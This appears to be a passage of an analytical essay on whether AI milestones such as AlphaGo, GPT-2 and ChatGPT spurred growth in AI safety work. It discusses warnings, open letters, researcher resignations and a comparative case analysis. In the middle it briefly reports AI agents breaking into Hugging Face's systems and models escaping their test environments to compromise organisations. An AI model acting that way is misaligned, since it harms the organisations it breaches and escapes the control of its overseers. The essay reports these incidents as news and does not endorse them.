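People who watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol could see a triumph for science, a threat to jobs or a reason to invest in AI. They could not learn from the match itself that AI might one day escape human control. For a milestone to lead to safety work, someone people trust probably has to say that it implies danger. People may also need to see that others take the warning seriously. Karnofsky, for example, took AI risk much more seriously once he saw that respected researchers had received *Superintelligence* well.

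### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no milestone would ever make it socially safe to act as if human-level AI were close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

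A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thinks advances in AI will always be more like smoke, because the AI effect lets people explain any of them away. He considers the effect partly justified, since the tasks machines master first tend to be ones that people had thought were harder than they are. He thought AlphaGo looked more like real progress than Deep Blue had, but accepted that anyone could publicly argue otherwise.

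*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People never reached that agreement, and there was no visible public alarm when AI systems won gold in July 2025.

Grace (2021) doubts that people need an alarm. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. In her view, people usually come to act on a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few brave individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of her essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that alarms may well be rare, but that this is bad news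 because without them people have no way to establish that everyone knows about a danger.

### Warnings about AlphaGo and GPT-2

AlphaGo prompted few warnings about AI risk. Yudkowsky found the result alarming, but he had little standing among AI researchers, and even the Future of Life Institute played down the danger during the match.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. For that reason, it published sample texts and a small version of the model but held back the full version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

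Many researchers responded with ridicule. News reports said OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and researchers joked that they also had results too dangerous to publish. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Critics suspected a publicity stunt and complained that other scientists couldn't check the results. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released a replica of the full-size model, which made OpenAI's caution look pointless.

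This roughly fits the smoke experiment, since a researcher who shared OpenAI's worry had to side with the people everyone was laughing at. But the warning also had weaknesses. It concerned spam and fake news, so even a reader who believed it had little reason to work on loss of control. OpenAI also gained publicity from the warning, and outsiders could not test it. By contrast, software makers could check Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview.

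### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter thus named a particular milestone and proposed a response to it. When Kahn (2023) reported on it on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque. The total eventually passed 31,000.

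No pause followed, but Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Euronews (2023) that the response was greater than the organisers had expected. The press covered the letter widely, it was cited in a US Senate hearing, and the European Parliament formally replied to it. By September, Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, had shifted his hopes to an upcoming British summit on AI safety, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). A year after the letter was published, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that it had sparked a global debate.

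The letter also listed so many worries, from propaganda and job losses to loss of control, that a signature doesn't show which ones a person shared. Some of its secondary requests were more successful than the main one. It asked for public funding of technical safety research and new public bodies to oversee AI, and several governments provided some of both within a year.

Hinton had not signed the letter. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that on 1 May he announced he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had acted very responsibly. His warning was harder to dismiss as marketing than the one about GPT-2, because he had helped invent the technology and had just given up a job at one of the companies selling it. No particular grant or law followed from his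 departure, but he is the first signatory listed on the next big warning.

### The extinction statement

The next warning, published on 30 May 2023, was close to a deliberate fire alarm. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence asking the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. A short introduction explains that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the organisers want "to create common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Yudkowsky uses the same term for what a fire alarm creates. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement for the effective altruism community, expressed hope that the risk would become more acceptable to discuss.

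*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement by the first day. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. David Silver, one of the main researchers behind AlphaGo, also signed, so AlphaGo's makers did warn about AI, but seven years after the match.

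The three chief executives were unlikely to sign a demand to stop their own work. The one-sentence statement contained no demands, so they could say publicly that the danger was real, which made the idea harder to dismiss as a fringe belief. But it committed them to very little, and the signatories may have agreed with one another less than it seemed. Two days later one signatory, the security expert Schneier (2023), wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should learn not to sign group statements. He expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

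Politicians began using the statement almost at once. British prime minister Rishi Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. European Commission president von der Leyen quoted it that September in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). Sunak quoted it in October in the speech that announced Britain's AI Safety Institute. He also said people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk yet and he did not want to be "alarmist", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023).

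However, the statement can't have produced the institute's first funding, because a UK Government (2023) announcement on 24 May, six days before the statement, already mentions the £100 million taskforce. The pause letter could have played a part, since ministers announced the taskforce the month after it. The extinction statement more plausibly influenced what the money was for. In May the government still described the taskforce mainly as a way to advance Britain's AI capability and improve public services, with safety as one part of its work. By October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

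Taken literally, Yudkowsky's prediction still held in 2023. No system convinced everyone that human-level AI was near, and the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction was the same as in 2022. He had also allowed that, late in the process, it might become respectable to say that such AI was perhaps 15 years away, which is close to what Bengio said in 2023. But although there was no alarm, people acted without one. Researchers changed what they worked on, governments set up new bodies, and a prime minister talked about extinction in a speech. Grace's account fits this better, because the change came gradually, as one respected person after another spoke.

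Who signs a warning seems to matter more than how many people sign it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It has over 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, yet Pew's polls show hardly any rise in public concern afterwards.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

In February 2026 a safety researcher left Anthropic to study poetry, distressed by the pace of AI progress and the company's role in it. Newton (2026) recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the departure caused "a minor stir".

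On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the hazards kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

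Two days later, Newton reported that the post had 159 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI, which would have had about 6 million. X counts repeated views by the same person, so both posts had fewer readers than views, but the gap is still large. Professional standing can't explain it, because Leike had jointly led OpenAI's alignment team, while few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

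Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, then confirmed what Coxon had said. He wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply drew 41 million views.

### Explanations for the September reaction

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that people had warned about AI for years, but their warnings didn't spread beyond their own communities because the public wasn't interested. He argues that the public became more receptive in 2026 as AI solved famous mathematical problems and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lambert doesn't share Coxon's fear. He considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and thinks many employees of the leading companies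 have lost touch with the outside world.

The break-in at Hugging Face was easier for outsiders to understand than a score on a mathematics test, because anyone can see why it is bad for software to get into another company's computers. Newton notes similar cases in which Anthropic's models left their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* would class an escape of this kind as a "warning shot", a sign of danger that doesn't necessarily show how close human-level AI is.

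Hubinger's case is Newton's best evidence that conditions had changed. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Claude was released and when few people had heard of Anthropic. By September 2026, the company was worth $965 billion and preparing to go public, and his warning reached tens of millions of people. But he also had Coxon's audience, so the comparison doesn't show how far his post would have spread on its own.

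Conditions can't be the whole explanation, because another warning came out only days before Coxon's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the risks of self-improving AI in milder language in a blog post called *An Alien Mind*, but Coxon's post made the subject a national conversation. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks AI companies make poor messengers because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing or of seeking rules that suit them. That accusation was harder to make against Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), two months before he would have received them (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

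Press coordination also helped the post spread. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the post, but gives no evidence. Lambert regards all this as normal, opportunistic publicity, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

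Newton also mentions a general turn in public opinion against AI. This is the weakest explanation, because Pew found almost no change in concern between June 2025 and June 2026. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, or people who were already concerned may have come to care more, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

### What happened by December 2026

Some of the political activity around the time of the resignation had other causes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier in September, apparently before Coxon posted. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation two days after the post, but it was about the attack on Hugging Face.

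Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which the company would keep building. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement received more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter.

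On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Pressure from staff and the public may have contributed, but he didn't give it as the reason. Investors seem to have been untroubled, since Anthropic had gone public that month at a valuation about 50% higher than in September.

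None of this shows that safety work grew. Coxon left the industry, and he had not been a safety researcher. If safety staff follow Bengio's advice, fewer people will do this work at the leading companies, though some may continue it elsewhere. It is also too early to count new organisations or papers.

### Built-up concern or luck

If Lambert is right about the dry ground, milestones can build concern that doesn't show until something else triggers it. Olympiad gold had no visible effect at the time, but it may have made people a little readier to believe Coxon a year later. Similarly, watching language models improve since GPT-3 may have made experts readier to sign the 2023 letter about GPT-4. If so, looking for faster growth in the two years after each milestone would give too much credit to the last milestone before an outburst of concern and too little to the earlier ones.

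Coxon's post may also have spread mostly by luck. Many researchers have left AI companies with a warning, and attention on social media is extremely uneven because people see and share what is already popular. Given enough of these warnings, one might reach a huge audience without any change in what the public believes. Lambert and Newton wrote their explanations within two days of the event, when they already knew how far the post had spread. Newton admits that it made little impression on him at first, and Lambert says even the most seasoned commentators would not have predicted its reach. If nobody could tell beforehand that the ground was dry, the metaphor may only describe the post's spread, not explain it.

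Built-up concern is also too easy an explanation, since anyone can claim that any ignored milestone contributed to it, so it needs evidence of its own. If concern had accumulated, later warnings should also spread unusually well, including those without a newspaper exclusive, and people who enter the field in 2027 should mention advances or incidents from before the resignation. If the resignation drew attention by luck, the next researcher to resign should get an audience closer to Leike's. The subject stayed in the news through November, which slightly favours built-up concern, but a single post seen that many times could have kept it there.

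## Comparing the milestones on all factors at once

None of the six factors alone separates the milestones that led to more safety work from those that didn't. Safety work may grow only when two or three factors occur together, and checking this requires comparing all the milestones at once. Social scientists who study revolutions and welfare states also have few cases and many possible causes, and they have developed methods for this problem.

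### Three tools for comparing a few cases

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods of comparison in 1843. His method of agreement looks for what all cases of an outcome have in common. If several dinner guests fall ill and the fish is the only dish they all ate, the fish is the likely cause. His method of difference compares two cases that are alike in every way but one. If two guests ate the same meal except that only one had the fish, and only that guest fell ill, the evidence against the fish is much stronger.

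Sekhon notes in *Quality Meets Quantity* that the method of difference describes an experiment, in which a researcher can add or remove the suspected cause and leave everything else alone. History rarely provides two cases that differ only in that cause. InstructGPT and ChatGPT come close, but they differed in price, format and publicity. Mill himself ridiculed people who applied this kind of reasoning to the prosperity of nations, since one country can prosper without the causes that helped another.

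The second tool is the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, so having a ticket is necessary to win a lottery. A condition is sufficient if the outcome always follows. Checkmate is sufficient to win a game of chess, but it isn't necessary, because the other player may resign. A single clear counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or that it is sufficient.

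The sociologist Charles Ragin developed the third tool, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), to find combinations of causes. A researcher codes each case yes or no on each factor, finds the combinations for which the outcome always occurs, and drops any factor that makes no difference. Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa give an example in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* of 16 rich democracies, seven of which had generous welfare states. All seven had strong unions, a corporatist industrial system, and strong left-wing parties or a socially homogeneous population (or both). None of the other nine had this combination.

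Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, measures the fit of a combination by its consistency, which is the share of cases with the combination that also have the outcome. A score of 1 means there are no exceptions. He considers anything below 0.7 substantially inconsistent.

### Twelve milestones and six factors

Coding rules matter a great deal with so few cases. The table below uses these:

- **Attention:** an audience or user base in the millions within three months.
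- **Use:** outsiders could run the same system within a year without the developer's approval.
- **Generality:** one finished system could visibly do many unrelated kinds of task.
- **Surprise:** forecasts recorded beforehand put the milestone at least three years later, or gave it less than a 10% chance.
- **Readiness:** the field spent at least $3 million in the previous calendar year.
- **Warnings:** within six months, someone with standing in AI publicly connected the milestone to loss of control or another severe harm.

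A question mark means the evidence is missing or mixed. The outcome columns repeat the earlier verdicts, with "yes" for strong and "no" for none.

| Milestone | Attention | Use | Generality | Surprise | Readiness | Warnings | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | No | ? | No | No | No | No |
| Watson | Yes | No | No | ? | No | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | ? | No | ? | No | No | Weak | No |
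| Atari player | No | ? | No | ? | No | No | Weak | Weak |
| AlphaGo | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | No | Weak | No |
| GPT-2 | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-3 | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Weak | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mathematics results, 2022 | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
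| Olympiad gold | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proofs of open problems | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early | Too early |

ChatGPT is the only milestone with a clear "yes" for either group. It also has a "yes" on every factor except surprise, which can't be assessed because there is no forecast to check. This makes it easy to show that a factor isn't sufficient but very hard to show that it isn't necessary.

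### Factors one at a time

| Factor | Case against its being sufficient | Case against its being necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Watson | GPT-3, if it led to growth |
| Use | AlphaFold 2 | GPT-3, if it led to growth |
| Generality | GPT-2 | AlphaGo, if it led to growth |
| Surprise | Olympiad gold | None available |
| Readiness | AlphaFold 2 | The Atari player, if it led to growth |
| Warnings | None so far | GPT-3, if it led to growth |

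The last column depends entirely on milestones weakly linked to growth. Anyone who rejects those links can still claim that attention, use, generality, readiness and warnings are all necessary. For outsiders, the only possible exception is the Atari-playing system.

Readiness can't be strictly necessary for AI safety work to grow, because people started the first organisations and made the first grants when almost nothing was in place. At most, readiness could be necessary for a large and rapid response to a milestone.

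Every factor except warnings was present at some milestone that did not lead to growth in safety work. This is only weak evidence that warnings are enough to cause growth, because ChatGPT is the only milestone that had such warnings and whose outcome is known. Bengio and others who warned about AI in 2023 were also responding to ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their warnings were not a fully separate cause. The rule for counting warnings also excludes OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because it concerned spam and fake news. If any warning from a respected laboratory counted, GPT-2 would be a counterexample.

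The 2026 proofs will be a second case. If safety work has not grown faster than its trend by 2028, then warnings are not enough to speed up its growth, even when a general system has beaten forecasts and the field is well funded.

### Factors in pairs

Leaving out surprise, the other five factors form ten pairs. Among the milestones with known outcomes, six of these pairs occur only in ChatGPT: attention with use, attention with generality, and warnings with each of the other four factors. Each of the six has a perfect consistency of 1, but only because its single case had the outcome. The other four pairs can be tested a little better.

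| Pair | Milestones with both | Clear growth |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness and use | GPT-2, AlphaFold 2, ChatGPT | 1 of 3 |
| Readiness and generality | GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, Olympiad gold | 1 of 4 |
| Readiness and attention | AlphaGo, ChatGPT | 1 of 2 |
| Use and generality | GPT-2, ChatGPT | 1 of 2 |

No clear growth followed AlphaFold 2 or GPT-2, although both combined readiness with direct use. This weakens an otherwise plausible explanation, that a funded field could hire people who had been impressed by a chatbot. The combination of readiness and generality does better if GPT-3 counts as a cause of the organisations founded in 2021, but even then its consistency is only 0.5.

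GPT-2 is a problem for three of the four pairs, and even for readiness, use and generality combined. This is probably because GPT-2 wrote much worse than ChatGPT did, but how well a system works isn't one of the six factors. In *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, Mahoney and Terrie (2007) consider a missing factor a serious problem in this kind of research, which tries to explain particular cases as completely as possible. A missing factor is sometimes acceptable in a statistical study of average effects.

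Comparing GPT-3 with Olympiad gold suggests that something else is missing too. They have the same answers on every factor except surprise, which is unknown for GPT-3. If GPT-3 led to growth in safety work and Olympiad gold didn't, the other five factors can't explain the difference.

### Sixty-four combinations and a dozen cases

Six yes-or-no factors allow 64 combinations. Leaving out surprise reduces this to 32, and the eleven milestones with known outcomes fill seven to nine of them, depending on how one resolves the question marks. *An Introduction to Applied Data Analysis with Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (Legewie, 2013) puts the minimum for QCA at about ten cases, so the milestones barely qualify.

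Empty combinations matter because the researcher has to decide what would have happened in them. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* (Cooper and Glaesser, 2016) discusses a study of ten attempts to shame countries into better fishing practices. The study used five factors, and its ten cases filled eight of the 32 possible combinations. If the researcher assumes that shaming would have failed in all the empty combinations, the analysis gives three fairly complicated recipes for success. If the software fills them in whatever way gives the shortest answer, the analysis finds that shaming works whenever the change is convenient, or whenever the target both needs future deals and faces political damage at home. The shorter answer leaves out scientific backing for the criticism, even though all five successful attempts had it.

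The milestones have the same problem. On the cautious assumption that every untried combination would have failed, growth requires attention, use, generality, readiness and warnings all at once. If one prefers short explanations, any of these three fits equally well:

- warnings alone;
- attention together with use;
- attention together with generality.

All three explanations rely on ChatGPT as evidence. Choosing between them would require a milestone that had, for example, a huge audience and free access but no warnings, and there hasn't been one.

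Even when two milestones share a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had an effect. If separate coin tosses decided whether AlphaGo and ChatGPT had each of the six factors, the chance that they would share at least one would be 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%. Someone who compares only these two milestones will therefore very likely find a shared factor, whether or not it had any effect.

Mahoney and Terrie are less pessimistic about small numbers of cases. They cite a calculation by Douglas Dion that as few as five cases may give 95% confidence that a condition is necessary. Counting the weak links as real gives five milestones that led to growth among insiders: AlexNet, the Atari player, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. None of the factors is present in all five as coded. If the rule for generality covered methods as well as finished systems, all five would arguably have it, and generality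 would be the only factor that could be necessary. But four of the five links are doubtful, and loosening the rule because it gives a neat result would introduce the hindsight that a coding rule should prevent.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, doubts that such comparisons can show causes. He argues that Mill's methods work with a few cases only if causes always produce their effects, the data contain no measurement errors, each outcome has only one cause, and causes don't interact. All four assumptions are doubtful here. Musk's gift and *Superintelligence* helped the field grow, in addition to any effect the milestones had, and warnings probably had more effect on people who had tried ChatGPT. The lists of organisations also contain known errors.

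### What changes if AlphaGo is a trigger

According to Thiem and colleagues, the sociologist John Goldthorpe objected in the 1990s that one case on the wrong side of a yes-or-no line could change a QCA result. Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013) tested this on the welfare-state data by removing each country in turn, then reversing each country's outcome in turn, and checking whether the result stayed the same. Two typing errors in Hug's own data recorded Germany and the Netherlands as not having generous welfare states, although the earlier coding had them as generous. Neither country had strong unions in these data, so with the errors corrected, the generous countries no longer all have strong unions.

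AlphaGo is worth testing in the same way because it is popularly seen as a trigger, but the growth figures mostly don't support that. Suppose first that the popular account is right, and that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were the only triggers. Of the milestones with a known outcome, only these two had both attention and readiness, since Deep Blue and Watson came too early and the other later ones lacked a mass audience. Attention with readiness would then be both necessary and sufficient for growth, with a consistency of 1. The explanation would be that growth happens when the public notices AI and the field is prepared to take advantage.

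Recoding AlphaGo as a non-trigger lowers the consistency of attention combined with readiness from 1 to 0.5. Direct use, the generality of a finished system and credible warnings all become possible necessary conditions again, because AlphaGo was the only trigger without them. Under either coding, Watson shows that attention isn't sufficient, AlphaFold 2 shows that direct use and readiness aren't, and GPT-2 shows that generality isn't.

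The explanation depends on where the threshold for readiness is set, even if AlphaGo did trigger growth. The field spent about $3.3 million in 2015, just above the threshold. If the threshold were $5 million, AlphaGo would match Deep Blue and Watson on every factor except surprise, which is unknown, and no combination of the other factors could explain why only AlphaGo led to growth.

GPT-2's classification depends just as much on the rule for attention. GPT-2 made headlines but had no recorded audience in the millions. If headlines counted as attention, then, leaving surprise aside, GPT-2 would differ from ChatGPT only in lacking warnings about severe harm, and Mill's method of difference would seem to identify warnings as the cause. If GPT-2's warning about fake news also counted, the two would have no known difference. In both cases, the table would omit the difference in quality, which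 anyone who used both systems would notice first.

Ragin recommends reporting how a result changes as the researcher lowers the consistency threshold, partly so that nobody can choose a convenient one. The same precaution makes sense for coding rules, because a finding about the milestones is weak if it holds only with a $3 million bar.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains what goes wrong when researchers study only cases that had the outcome they want to explain. Several scholars had looked only at fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and concluded that growth was helped by governments suppressing or controlling labour movements. Geddes scored labour suppression in a much larger set of developing countries and found it just as often in the slow-growing ones.

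A comparison of only AlphaGo and ChatGPT has this fault. Adding ten other milestones helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because AlphaFold 2 is an attractive comparison because so little safety work followed it. The twelve also leave out AlphaZero, which was evidence against generality as an explanation. A fairer sample would come from a list of AI advances compiled for another purpose, with every entry coded before anyone looked at the growth of safety work.

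The year in which a study ends can also bias the result. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile's political groups were learning to control inflation. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33% to 10% or less, but inflation later rose again. Someone writing a history of AI safety at the end of 2022 would have seen many new technical organisations and probably given GPT-3 most of the credit. The "no" for Olympiad gold is provisional for the same reason, since the two years after it don't end until July 2027.

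Mahoney and Terrie reply that critics like Geddes misunderstand the aim of many comparative studies. Choosing cases by outcome biases an estimate of the average effect across a large population. It is less of a problem for someone who wants to explain particular events and studies all the cases to which the explanation applies. It is reasonable to ask why safety papers multiplied in 2024, even though the increase prompted the question. But Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* holds that researchers should worry about selection bias even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. Mahoney and Terrie's defence also doesn't cover general claims such as "public access to AI leads to safety work".

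Sekhon has a different objection to Geddes. Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats bring about social revolutions. In Latin America she found seven military defeats that were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and only one revolution, in Bolivia, that followed a defeat. Sekhon agrees that these cases disprove a strict rule, but thinks they support the weaker claim that foreign threats make revolution more likely.

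A factor could also make growth in safety work more likely without being necessary or sufficient. One of the four milestones with a mass audience led to clear growth, compared with none of the seven without one. The pattern is the same for milestones that outsiders could freely use (one of three) and those they couldn't (none of six). Because only ChatGPT led to clear growth, any factor it had will be associated with growth in this comparison, including irrelevant ones such as a release in November.

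### Overlapping effects and a steady curve

The effects of milestones that come close together are hard to separate, even with good coding. The two-year periods after GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 overlap by about a year and a half. ChatGPT came five months after the 2022 mathematics results and less than four months before GPT-4. The topics of new research helped rule out AlphaFold 2, but they help much less with ChatGPT and GPT-4, since a paper about attacks on chatbots could be a response to either.

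Because the milestones are so close together, it is also easy to find one shortly before any burst of growth. From Watson's victory in February 2011 to December 2026, all but about 19 months fall within two years after one of the twelve milestones. A burst that began at a random time in that period would therefore have about a 90% chance of following a milestone within two years.

This partly supports a rival account, in which the field grew along a steady curve and people matched milestones to it afterwards. More researchers train more students, and more organisations attract more donors, so growth could compound without milestones such as AlphaGo or ChatGPT. McAleese's exponential curve for technical organisations and spending around the AlphaGo match both fit this account.

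The steady curve can't explain the 2024 jump in safety papers or the new government institutes. Even for technical organisations, a curve fitted to fifteen years of data smooths out bursts that last a year or two, such as the one in 2021 and 2022, so a good fit over the whole period is poor evidence that no bursts happened.

### Following individual decisions

A researcher can also study a single case closely enough to see how a cause worked. Mahoney and Terrie call this process tracing and compare it to detective work, since a detective can solve one murder without studying many similar ones. Some evidence strongly supports an explanation, like a "smoking gun", and some rules one out, like an airtight alibi. An explanation also becomes doubtful if nobody can find the steps by which the suspected cause would have produced the outcome.

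Dates are the clearest way to rule out a cause. The extinction statement, for example, came too late to explain the British taskforce's first funding. Karnofsky's account is nearly as strong evidence that AlphaGo did not lead to Open Philanthropy's funding. It removes the most important grants from AlphaGo's possible effects, which recoding the table could not do.

Bengio's account is the closest thing to proof that ChatGPT led to safety work, because he describes each step between trying the chatbot and deciding to change his research. It also shows that ChatGPT's effect on him depended on his having already read a book by Russell. The table can't capture this interaction, because its yes-or-no code for readiness describes the whole field rather than what one person had read.

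Such accounts are rare, and they come mostly from prominent people. Hardly any of the researchers behind the 2024 jump in safety papers have explained publicly why they chose the subject. ChatGPT may have alarmed some of them, while others may have followed a grant, a supervisor or a fashionable topic. Asking them now would help, although people tend to credit famous events when they look back. Grant applications, research proposals and emails from the autumn of 2022 would be better evidence, because their writers didn't yet know that ChatGPT was coming.
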